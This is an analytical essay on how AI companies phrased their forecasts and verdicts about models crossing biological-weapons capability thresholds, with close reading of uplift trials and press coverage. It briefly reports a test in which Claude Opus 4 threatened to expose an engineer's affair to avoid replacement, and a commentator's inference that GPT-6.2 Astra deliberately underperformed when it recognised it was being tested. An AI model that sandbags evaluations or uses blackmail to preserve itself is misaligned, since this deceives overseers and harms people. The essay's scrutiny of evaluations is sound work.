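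In the post, OpenAI sounded more confident about capability than about misuse. It expected models to become capable enough to count as High, but wrote only that the underlying abilities "could also potentially be misused" to help people with minimal expertise. It added that access to laboratories and materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one. It also acknowledged that its capability assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that they could not definitively predict misuse.

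OpenAI executives gave the news site Axios a similar warning, which Fortune (2025) relayed. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company was "expecting some of the successors of our o3" to reach High. His statement was more informative than the blog post because it specified OpenAI's own models and did not imply that every new one would reach High. Jackson (2025) relied mainly on the blog post for the eWeek article *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*.

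| Where | What might happen | How likely | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, blog post | AI models reach High | "We expect" | "upcoming" |
| Heidecke, quoted by Fortune | Some successors of o3 reach High | "expecting" | After o3 |
| Fortune, describing the executives' view | Models trigger the "high-risk classification" | "anticipate" | "soon" |
| Jackson, headline | Models help bad actors create bioweapons | "May" | "Next" models |
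| Jackson, opening | Models carry a higher risk of such use | "might" | "next" models |
| Jackson, later in the article | Models reach High | "expects" | "upcoming" |

Neither outlet turned OpenAI's expectation into a certainty. The "May" in eWeek's headline doesn't weaken "expect", because it refers to misuse, about which OpenAI had been just as tentative. Jackson's opening sentence is less accurate. It says the models "might" carry a higher risk, which leaves readers unsure whether OpenAI expected any change at all. OpenAI expected its models to become more capable, which makes misuse more dangerous unless safeguards keep up. Later, the article uses the correct verb and gives the definition of High from the post's footnote.

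Fortune reported that OpenAI expected models to reach its High level soon, but was unclear about what that level measures. It described the company's concern that "without these mitigations models will soon be capable of" helping novices. Mitigations such as refusals and filters restrict what users can get from a model but don't remove the underlying capability. The High level measures that capability, so a model can reach it even if the safeguards work perfectly. Fortune's phrase "high-risk classification" could also lead readers to confuse capability with risk. The phrase would have fitted the 2023 framework, which rated risk, but by June 2025 OpenAI was classifying capability.

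Fortune also described novice uplift as "allowing those with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons". OpenAI had written nearly the same thing in its footnote, that meaningful assistance would enable novices to create threats, so any exaggeration was partly the company's own. Neither article mentioned the 2021 baseline, which OpenAI had also left out of the footnote.

### Anthropic's next model and Google's alarm

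One day before the deep research card came out, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it saw a "substantial probability" that its next model "might" require ASL-3 safeguards. This forecast has two hedges and no number, but it refers to a particular model, so readers would know when to check it. It also predicts a decision about safeguards, which the public can observe, whereas OpenAI predicted a capability that its tests could not directly measure.

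Three months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. This fulfilled the forecast, even though Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the capability threshold. A forecast about safeguards is weaker evidence of danger than one about capabilities, because a company could fulfil it by becoming more cautious while its models stayed the same.

In later coverage, Jackson wrote that Anthropic had sent a letter to the White House in March 2025 after its tests showed "alarming improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to help with parts of bioweapons development. She did not mention the company's forecast for the next model.

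Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", which play the same role as OpenAI's High. Each has a lower alert threshold, which marks the point where a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN threats.

An alert threshold is a more disciplined way to say "near", because the company decides in advance what will trigger it and the time between tests gives the word a rough meaning. It still doesn't give a probability. If the threshold is very low, models will reach it long before there is any danger, and if it is too high, there may not be time to respond. Once one model has reached it, later models usually will too, and the alert can't show how much closer they are to the critical level. The name can also cause confusion, because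 a journalist who shortens "reached the alert threshold" to "reached the threshold" turns a warning that the critical level may be near into a statement that the model is already there.

### Whether the forecast came true

In July 2025, five months after the deep research card, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It did so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. That August, it classified the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High on the same grounds.

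OpenAI started applying its High safeguards soon after the forecast, but it had predicted that models would *cross* the threshold, and a precautionary classification doesn't establish whether the model did. The model may have crossed, or it may have come close enough that OpenAI could no longer tell. In the second case, "on the cusp" would still have been a fair description.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used the leading models of mid-2025, so it is the most direct evidence on whether models of that generation helped novices. It was too small to give a definite answer, and its comparison group had the internet as it was at the time, not the tools of 2021.

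*Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's summary of a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and downgraded the rating that autumn. The article said OpenAI had flagged the model because it "could help users with limited education create biological hazards". OpenAI had published the high-risk rating as a precaution, but The Decoder presented it as a finding.

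The same report described users who received step-by-step guides that employees said high school biology students could follow. These guides resemble what OpenAI had forecast, though they may contain nothing that a search engine would not have found. The Decoder noted that it was still an open question whether chatbots create new risks or just make existing information easier to find. The answer affects whether a model meets OpenAI's definition of High, which counts only help that novices would not otherwise have had.

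OpenAI's wording became firmer during 2026. In its card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI was still "treating" them as High in biology. In November, it "determined" that the two GPT-6.2 models met the High threshold, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. That was almost 21 months after the deep research card, so the forecast came true after either five months or almost 21, depending on whether treating a model as High as a precaution counts as crossing the threshold. A model may have first met the definition well before OpenAI was willing to state that conclusion.

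### Preparing for Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, contained a similar warning about the next level up. The company wrote that it was "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold" and was developing four representative scenarios to guide its threat analysis and safeguards. Mowshowitz added "in Bio" in brackets when he quoted the sentence. The sentence cannot refer to cybersecurity, because OpenAI had already rated both models Critical in that area.

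In OpenAI's framework, the Critical threshold for biology requires much greater abilities than High. A model meets it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of engineering or making a biological threat without human intervention.

The sentence in the GPT-6.2 card is harder to interpret than the one from February 2025. OpenAI had then written that its models were close to the threshold and that it expected them to cross it. This time it described only its own preparations. "Prepare for crossing", with no "possible" or "if", sounds as if OpenAI still expected a crossing. But a careful company would also start work on safeguards for an event it thought unlikely, especially if they would take a long time to build.

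The test results did not suggest a sudden jump in ability. SecureBio, which had written the virology questions in the deep research card, tested the flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". Mowshowitz summarised the results in OpenAI's card as a slight decline on the tests for High and a small net gain on those for Critical. Two outside experts found the model weak overall at coming up with threats, while another outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

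Some newer tests measure abilities relevant to the Critical threshold, but only indirectly. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quoted OpenAI's descriptions of several it called exploratory. One asks a model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology, on the theory that scientific creativity might open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. Sequitur's test measures how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, in simulation and with harmless organisms. A high score on any of these would show scientific ability, but someone would still have to judge how much that ability would help in making a weapon with real equipment.

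Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't". His best explanation for the uneven scores was that GPT-6.2 Astra had recognised it was being tested and performed below its ability. This is his inference, though he saw possible signs of it in the model's answers to SecureBio. If he is right, the scores understate how close the model is to Critical, and OpenAI would have good reason to prepare even though the measured gains were small.

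## "Cannot rule out": Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's later verdicts

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. These include filters that block answers useful for making biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible for Claude Opus 4", although it had been possible for every previous model. It called the activation "precautionary and provisional" because it had not found that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent two months later, also without finding that the model had crossed the company's threshold.

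A company can fail to rule out a danger because its model is dangerous or because its tests are weak. To judge which applied to Opus 4, a reader needs to know what Anthropic was required to demonstrate, how the model scored and what thresholds the company had set.

### A decision that needed no finding

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version that took effect eight days before the release, sets out the procedure:

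1. Staff check whether a model is notably more capable than the last one they tested in full. Six months of improvements in prompting and fine-tuning also count.
2. If it is, they try to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even if outsiders improve it with widely available techniques. They need a convincing account of how someone might cause harm, tests giving strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and proof that researchers with realistic resources cannot draw those skills out. They also make an informal forecast of how far scores will rise before the next round.
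3. If they succeed, the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards stay in place. If they fail, the company will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".
4. The company then applies the ASL-3 safeguards and runs a further assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4.

This is a rule-out standard. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" when it could not rule out the risk even though models were not "demonstrably close" to a threshold.

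Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the company decided to give its next top model, which became Opus 4, the stronger safeguards even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in advance and to start finding their faults. Opus 4 might therefore have launched under ASL-3 even with lower test scores.

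Anthropic was inconsistent about whether its policy required the safeguards. It wrote in the activation report that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model". In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4, the chapter on these tests opens with the line "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 Standard". Under the policy, the system card is right, because failing to rule out the risk is enough to require the safeguards. In the activation report, Anthropic presumably meant that nobody yet knew whether the model was capable enough to justify them. Someone who read only that report could conclude that Anthropic had adopted the safeguards voluntarily.

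The central phrase also varied in strength. Anthropic wrote that it could not "clearly" rule out the risk, that it could not "conclusively" rule it out and, in the activation report, that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3. A company that cannot conclusively rule out a danger may still think it very unlikely, but without the adverb, the phrase suggests that the company has no good argument against the danger.

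### What would have ruled the risk out

Anthropic divides its tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" tests. A poor score on a rule-out test shows that a model is below the threshold, while a high score on a rule-in test is evidence that the model has crossed it. Most of the tests of Opus 4 were rule-out tests.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with internet only | Acceptable risk at 2.8 times or less; significant added risk at 5 times or more | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
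| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions (27) | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Approaching human level |

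Anthropic published no rule for combining these results. Opus 4 scored below the threshold on the last two tests, scored above the expert average on the image questions and had mixed results on the rest. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte also questioned the models for three days. They noted "substantially increased risk" in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

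Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, gives the best indication of what would have been enough to rule out ASL-3. Anthropic ruled it out for Sonnet 4 and released the model with ordinary safeguards. But Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, which put it in a middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was still below the *rule-in* line of 80%. On this test, then, it applied the logic of a rule-in standard and cleared Sonnet 4 because the model had not been proved dangerous. The image questions could no longer help rule anything out, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts on them.

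Opus 4 exceeded 80% on the first virology task, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold, plausibly because the 83% score came from the best of five attempts and Anthropic expects "consistent, reliable performance" before it rules a capability in. Anthropic based its final decision on a judgment of all the evidence. If Opus 4 had scored about as well as Sonnet 4, Anthropic could probably have ruled the risk out, though it might still have used the stronger safeguards because of its earlier decision.

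### The acquisition trial

The only test in the table that measured people's performance was the trial of written plans. Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 people and gave them up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

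The control group scored 25% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the control group's to get its ratios of 1.70 and 2.53. In the previous round, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53. These ratios compare people's marks for plans, not their chances of making a weapon. All the participants made critical mistakes.

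Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk at acceptable levels. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, so the trial would have counted as reassuring if Anthropic had applied the cut-off mechanically. Instead, Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

That reading was right, because the trial was too small to distinguish a ratio of 2.53 from one of 2.8. Anthropic reported the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without defining the margins, but we can estimate a rough interval for the ratio under each usual meaning of "±". As with the invented trial earlier, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about √((s₁/25)² + (s₂/63)²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two averages.

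| Meaning of "± 13%" | Rough 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio |
|---|---|
| Spread between individuals, with eight people per group | 1.7 to 3.7 |
| 95% margin on each average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error of each average | 0.8 to 7.5 |

All three intervals include 2.8. Even on the first and most favourable reading, Anthropic would have needed more than a hundred people in each group to distinguish a ratio of about 2.5 from its threshold of 2.8.

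The same calculation weakens the verdict on Sonnet 4. On the first reading, the top of its interval is about 2.5, which is below the threshold, but on the second it is about 3.0, which is above it. Anthropic also acknowledged that participants in the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the one it released. The trial alone may therefore not have ruled out ASL-3 for either model.

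### "Not yet empirically established"

In the deployment safeguards report published alongside the release, Anthropic wrote that the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use such weapons "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established". The trial results don't contradict this, because the trial measured written plans rather than the making or use of real weapons. In the system card, Anthropic had called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, since an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

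Both opponents and supporters of new restrictions could quote Anthropic accurately, the opponents by citing "not yet empirically established" from the safeguards report and the supporters by citing the announcement.

Anthropic chose the more sceptical phrase when explaining how good its safeguards needed to be. Without a figure for the risk, it set no numerical target for reducing it. It aimed only to place "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and rejected stricter interpretations that would have required it to block every path. The uncertainty that led Anthropic to adopt the safeguards also helped it justify a flexible standard for them.

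### Kaplan's two statements to TIME

The public first heard of the decision from TIME, which posted its exclusive before Anthropic's announcement and then took it down for a few hours. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quoted two very different statements by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. The first, about someone trying to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", was that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Later in the article, he said the company was not claiming to "know for sure this model is risky" but felt it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

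The second statement matches the official text. The first goes further by citing Anthropic's modelling as evidence of the danger. Kaplan was probably referring to the "probabilistic model" that Anthropic mentions in the system card as the basis for its best estimates of real-world uplift. The company did not publish those estimates. "Might be possible" could fairly describe a 1% chance or a 50% chance, so readers learn very little from the modelling without the number. Kaplan's first statement also named familiar diseases, which made it much more vivid than anything in the announcement.

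Perrigo gave the first statement more prominence. His opening sentence said that "today's newest AI models" might help terrorists "engineer a pandemic", which extended a remark about Opus 4 to the whole industry. Five paragraphs later, he reported that Anthropic was "not entirely certain" that the model posed severe risks. People usually say this when they are fairly sure, which Anthropic had not claimed to be. The article does make clear that the company had not ruled out the danger and might return to weaker safeguards after more testing.

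He also reported Kaplan's statement that people in the acquisition trial performed at a "significantly greater" level with Opus 4 than with Google or earlier models. The article left out the scores, the critical mistakes in the plans and Anthropic's line for acceptable risk, which was 2.8. With those details, readers could have seen that the model helped people a good deal with a written exercise and that the result was still below Anthropic's line.

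Other retellings changed the reason for the decision. In *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, an article on the technology site Xataka On, Pastor kept both of Kaplan's statements. But he first described a test in which Opus 4, playing an office assistant, threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. He then wrote that Anthropic activated ASL-3 "in response", though Anthropic had based the decision on weapons-related tests. Pastor also presented the safety levels as grades for models and placed current systems, "including Claude", at level 2, so his readers would have learned that Claude was apparently a level 2 model with level 3 safeguards.

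### Whether such tests can support the conclusion

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight AI developers' biological testing in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic had published the most evaluations, with ten for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg still concluded that existing tests "do not provide strong evidence" that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

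One of Ho and Berg's complaints was that outsiders could not interpret Anthropic's cut-offs. Anthropic had said that a ratio of 5 between the scores of people with Claude and those of the control group would indicate significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so people with Claude would have needed to score 125% to reach that ratio. They allowed that this might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the system card did not give the range of possible scores.

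Anthropic's alternative cut-off has the same problem. It was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which presumably means a gain of 80 percentage points. The control group scored 25%, so if 100% was the maximum, the group using Opus 4 could have scored at most four times as high, a gain of 75 points. It could not have reached either cut-off, because both require a control score of 20% or less. Anthropic may have expected a weaker control group when it chose the numbers. With a control score of 25%, the trial could have helped to rule out the danger but could not have confirmed it.

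Ho and Berg also responded to people who doubt the whole threat, who argue that making a weapon requires manual skill gained through practice and access to a well-equipped laboratory, and that written tests measure little of either. They thought that these sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, but agreed that only experiments in real laboratories could answer the objection properly. They also noted that companies have an incentive to test too little, because finding a danger would oblige them to add restrictions.

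Despite their criticism, Ho and Berg judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. This is consistent, because under a rule-out standard weak tests are a reason for more caution. Someone who prefers a rule-in standard could accept all their findings and still oppose the decision.

Anthropic responded to sceptics, though not to Ho and Berg by name, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025). It placed discussions of AI and biological risk firmly in the category of "low-probability/high-impact scenarios", without giving a figure for the probability, and mentioned that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk. This account was calmer than Kaplan's remark about COVID, and it showed that the company considered a catastrophe unlikely, which "cannot rule out" had not conveyed.

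The post also disclosed a 2024 laboratory study with eight participants. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, which the company took as a sign that practical know-how may be less of an obstacle than many believe. It cautioned that the study was very small and the tasks fairly basic. The low success rates in the later, much harder trial by Hong and colleagues suggest that practical difficulty is still an obstacle for most novices.

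### Reaching ASL-3 and being treated as ASL-3

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in Obsolete, he pointed out that the company had committed in 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3, but in his view its current policy did not define ASL-4.

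He wrote in his subtitle that Anthropic had released "a model it classified as risky", and he said the company's announcement was about Opus 4 "reaching ASL-3". In the next sentence he correctly reported that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. When Obsolete shared the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The commenter asked whether the company had technically kept its promise if it was only treating Opus 4 that way.

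Lovely does not report Anthropic making that argument, though it could have. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise was more specific because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was nearing those thresholds.

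The October 2024 revision explains much of the confusion. In the original scheme, a level described how dangerous a model was, so a model could "reach" ASL-3. Since the revision, ASL-3 has referred to a set of safeguards, and the capability threshold that requires them is called CBRN-3. In the newer terms, Opus 4 was under ASL-3 safeguards, but it was unknown whether it had reached CBRN-3. The old usage survived. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model "as an ASL-3 model".

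The commenter's question also matters for how much protection a precautionary classification gives. If a company's other duties began only when it *found* that a model had crossed a threshold, it could postpone them for years by leaving the question open. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly prevents this by requiring the company, whenever it upgrades a model's safeguards, to add any higher thresholds for which the new safeguards would be inadequate and to check that the model is far enough below them. The upgrade triggers these duties, so they applied to Opus 4 whether or not it had crossed CBRN-3. The policy contained the next threshold, CBRN-4, but left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update. Lovely therefore had a point about the missing detail, although Anthropic had defined the next capability level, as it said.

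### From "ruled out" to "a much less clear judgment"

Anthropic never announced a firm answer about Opus 4. Its later models became more capable, the "provisional" safeguards stayed, and attention moved to the higher threshold. The company had been confident about that threshold in May 2025, when it stated that it had "ruled out" the need for ASL-4 and that Opus 4 was still far from being able to substantially help a state weapons programme.

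The claim became weaker with later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, gives the company's determination that the model "does not cross" the CBRN-4 threshold. The company immediately qualified this, and it was already preparing ASL-4 safeguards for such weapons. A determination reports only what the company decided, so it leaves more room for doubt than "ruled out", which implies that the company has shown the capability to be absent.

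By February 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, the company was acknowledging in its log of policy updates that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". The threshold concerns AI that can automate AI research, not biological weapons, but the two are easy to confuse because Anthropic reports on both in the same cards. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's process for reaching its determinations was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

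Later that month Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with CB-1 and CB-2, which cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons respectively. In June 2026 it published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote, "we think the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

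"Can" makes that last sentence a positive claim about the model, which Anthropic had avoided in its verdict on Opus 4. Anthropic made a stronger claim about well-resourced groups than about novices, whom it only assumed the model could help. The difference makes sense because a well-resourced group already has laboratories and trained staff, so good advice may be the main thing it lacks, while a novice with the same advice may still fail in the laboratory. The word "unsafeguarded" is also essential, because without it the sentence would appear to describe what the public could get from the product.

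A model can significantly help a well-resourced group without crossing CB-2 if the help concerns known weapons, or if it falls short of what the group would need to make a novel one. Anthropic's summary did not specify which. The verdict might have been different under the 2025 wording. CBRN-4 covered models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programmes, for example by helping with novel weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. If "significantly" and "substantially" mean about the same, Anthropic came very close to saying that Mythos 5 met the old threshold. The verdict that it had not crossed the higher threshold is therefore partly a result of the new definition.

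The standard of proof had also changed. A "much less clear judgment" that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 would probably not have been enough under the 2025 policy. Anthropic seems to have remained cautious in practice, since the news site gentic.news reported that the company introduced protective measures for both thresholds. The same article argued that the system is biased towards "not crossed" because a crossing is so hard to prove, and proposed intermediate warning levels. The argument has some force for CB-2, but the bias ran the other way for CB-1, because Anthropic had been assuming that capability since Opus 4 without proving it.

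| Date | Model | Help for novices (CBRN-3, later CB-1) | Higher threshold (CBRN-4, later CB-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Not ruled out, so treated as crossed | "Ruled out" |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 safeguards kept | "Does not cross" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "Treat" as having CB-1 capabilities | Judged not crossed, but "much less clear" |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 treated as having CB-1 capabilities | Opus 5.5 "does not reach" it |

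Several verdicts in 2026 compared a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model did not advance "the capability frontier". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes that model as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. Such comparisons are an efficient way to assess a model that is plainly weaker than its predecessor, but any error in the earlier verdict carries over to the new one. The verdict on Opus 5 could be no more certain than the one on Fable 5, which Anthropic had found unclear. "Overall" is also imprecise, since a model can be weaker in general and still be better at some part of biology.

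No such comparison was available for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September described them as advancing the frontier, including in "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning", and again treated them as having CB-1 capabilities. Later that month Anthropic also used the verb "treat" for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards. Across these cards Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached without claiming to have found that it was. Gentic.news lost this distinction when it reported that Mythos 5 "met" CB-1.

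Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 let outsiders compare the word "treat" with the company's conduct. The report disclosed that Anthropic's own contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without the biological filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to this. People who read that Anthropic "treats" its models as dangerous would probably not have expected such a large exception, although contractors are not the general public and Anthropic's safeguards had always allowed exemptions for users it had vetted. Most of the press coverage led instead with the report's revised rating of the risk from misaligned AI.

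## "No definitive evidence": OpenAI's verdicts from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and do long research tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said OpenAI had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. The company did so as a precaution, though it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". A month before the launch, it had placed its best models below High. By November 2026, OpenAI had stopped expressing this doubt and "determined" that its newest models met the High threshold.

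### How much proof "definitive" demands

A company can truthfully write that it has "no definitive evidence" whether it has no evidence at all or strong evidence that falls just short of proof.

Anthropic made a different claim about Claude Opus 4 when it said it could not clearly rule out the risk. Suppose a company counts a capability as proven once it is 95% sure that the model has it, and as ruled out once it is 95% sure that the model lacks it. If the company puts the chance at 50%, it can write both "no definitive evidence" and "cannot rule out". At 1% it can write only the first, and at 99% only the second. OpenAI was therefore saying that it was not certain of the danger, and Anthropic that it was not certain of safety. OpenAI's decision to take precautions implies that it hadn't ruled the danger out either, but someone who heard only the first half of its sentence would not learn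 this.

OpenAI did not explain what would have counted as definitive. The most direct proof would be a novice making a weapon with the model's help, but no company can run that experiment. The next most direct would be a laboratory trial with harmless substitutes, but OpenAI reported none. It relied on written tests, computer tasks and expert opinion, which could hardly have been definitive whatever the results.

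The company also reworded its threshold in the verdict. It described help to "create severe biological harm" as "our defined threshold", but the framework defines High by "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats. Requiring severe harm makes the threshold harder to meet, because someone could make a small amount of a known agent without harming many people, though leaving out "counterfactual" makes it easier to meet. Later in the card, OpenAI gave another version, describing "the threshold of record" as helping novices to "acquire or create and deploy" known threats. A reader can't tell which of these versions the company lacked definitive evidence for.

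### Why OpenAI acted on a small improvement

OpenAI based its decision on "an incremental improvement" over models that were already on the cusp of High. It argued that each recent gain might look minor, but that such steps together "can move the model across" the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, but OpenAI wrote "can" and did not claim that the model had already crossed it.

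The scores were consistent with a small gain. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. It had the best score on 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but was still below the median scientist's 42%. OpenAI had previously published a score of 43% for its o3 model on that test, but lowered it after doing more to stop the model from finding the answers online.

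The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the agent performed at about the level of o3, except on tasks that required it to find and combine many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio chose these questions because o3 usually got them wrong, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two models compare on biology in general. But it supports SecureBio's narrower point that the agent was better at finding obscure information, which the testers thought would be particularly useful to an attacker.

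OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that rarely refused. They saw substantial potential for it to "significantly uplift users' capabilities", particularly those of graduate students and of researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. This is a much stronger statement than the verdict in the same card, but the two are consistent because the High threshold concerns novices. The experts thought that an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back months. They considered the real threat to be a resourceful novice willing to persist.

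OpenAI also designed its safeguards to prevent the model from helping experts with known threats, a scenario outside its definition of High. Someone who read only the verdict would think the company was worried about novices alone.

### A trial with novices

The card includes a trial with novices, but OpenAI reported it under safeguard testing and did not cite it in the verdict. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology. After at least a day of practice with ChatGPT agent, the participants took two one-hour quizzes, one on making the plant toxin abrin and the other on making anthrax. For one quiz they could use search engines but no language model, and for the other they could also use ChatGPT agent. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

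| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference | Rough 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points | −3.2 to +14.8 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points | −13.1 to +11.3 |

The intervals in the last column follow from the margins OpenAI published for each average. For the abrin quiz, these were 4.3 and 7.9 points, so the margin on the difference is √(4.3² + 7.9²), or about 9.0 points. The agent could have lowered the scores somewhat, made no difference to them or raised them by more than ten points.

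OpenAI had planned the trial to detect only a "large" effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, or about 13 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. The company tested whether the effect was larger than this and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. It concluded that the agent "did not have a large effect" on people's answers in this setting.

That test alone could not rule out a large effect. If OpenAI had used the same data to test the reverse, whether the effect was *smaller* than 0.6 standard deviations, the p-values would have been about 0.01 for anthrax and 0.05 for abrin. The conclusion is therefore reasonable for anthrax and borderline for abrin. OpenAI's cut-off was also stricter than usual, since researchers conventionally call an effect large from 0.8 standard deviations upwards.

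OpenAI later overstated this result. In its discussion of remaining risks, it wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which most people would take to mean that the agent gave them no important help. The trial had ruled out only a large effect, and not very firmly on one of the two quizzes. OpenAI also cited the trial as evidence of a low risk that someone could extract dangerous information piece by piece over many sessions. But participants had only an hour per quiz, while OpenAI's own analysis of likely attacks assumed weeks or months of persistent effort.

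The trial also could not show whether the model met the High threshold, which concerns what the underlying model can do without refusals and filters. Participants used a pre-release version of the public product, apparently with those safeguards in place. A poor result for the novices could mean that the model was not very helpful or that the safeguards worked.

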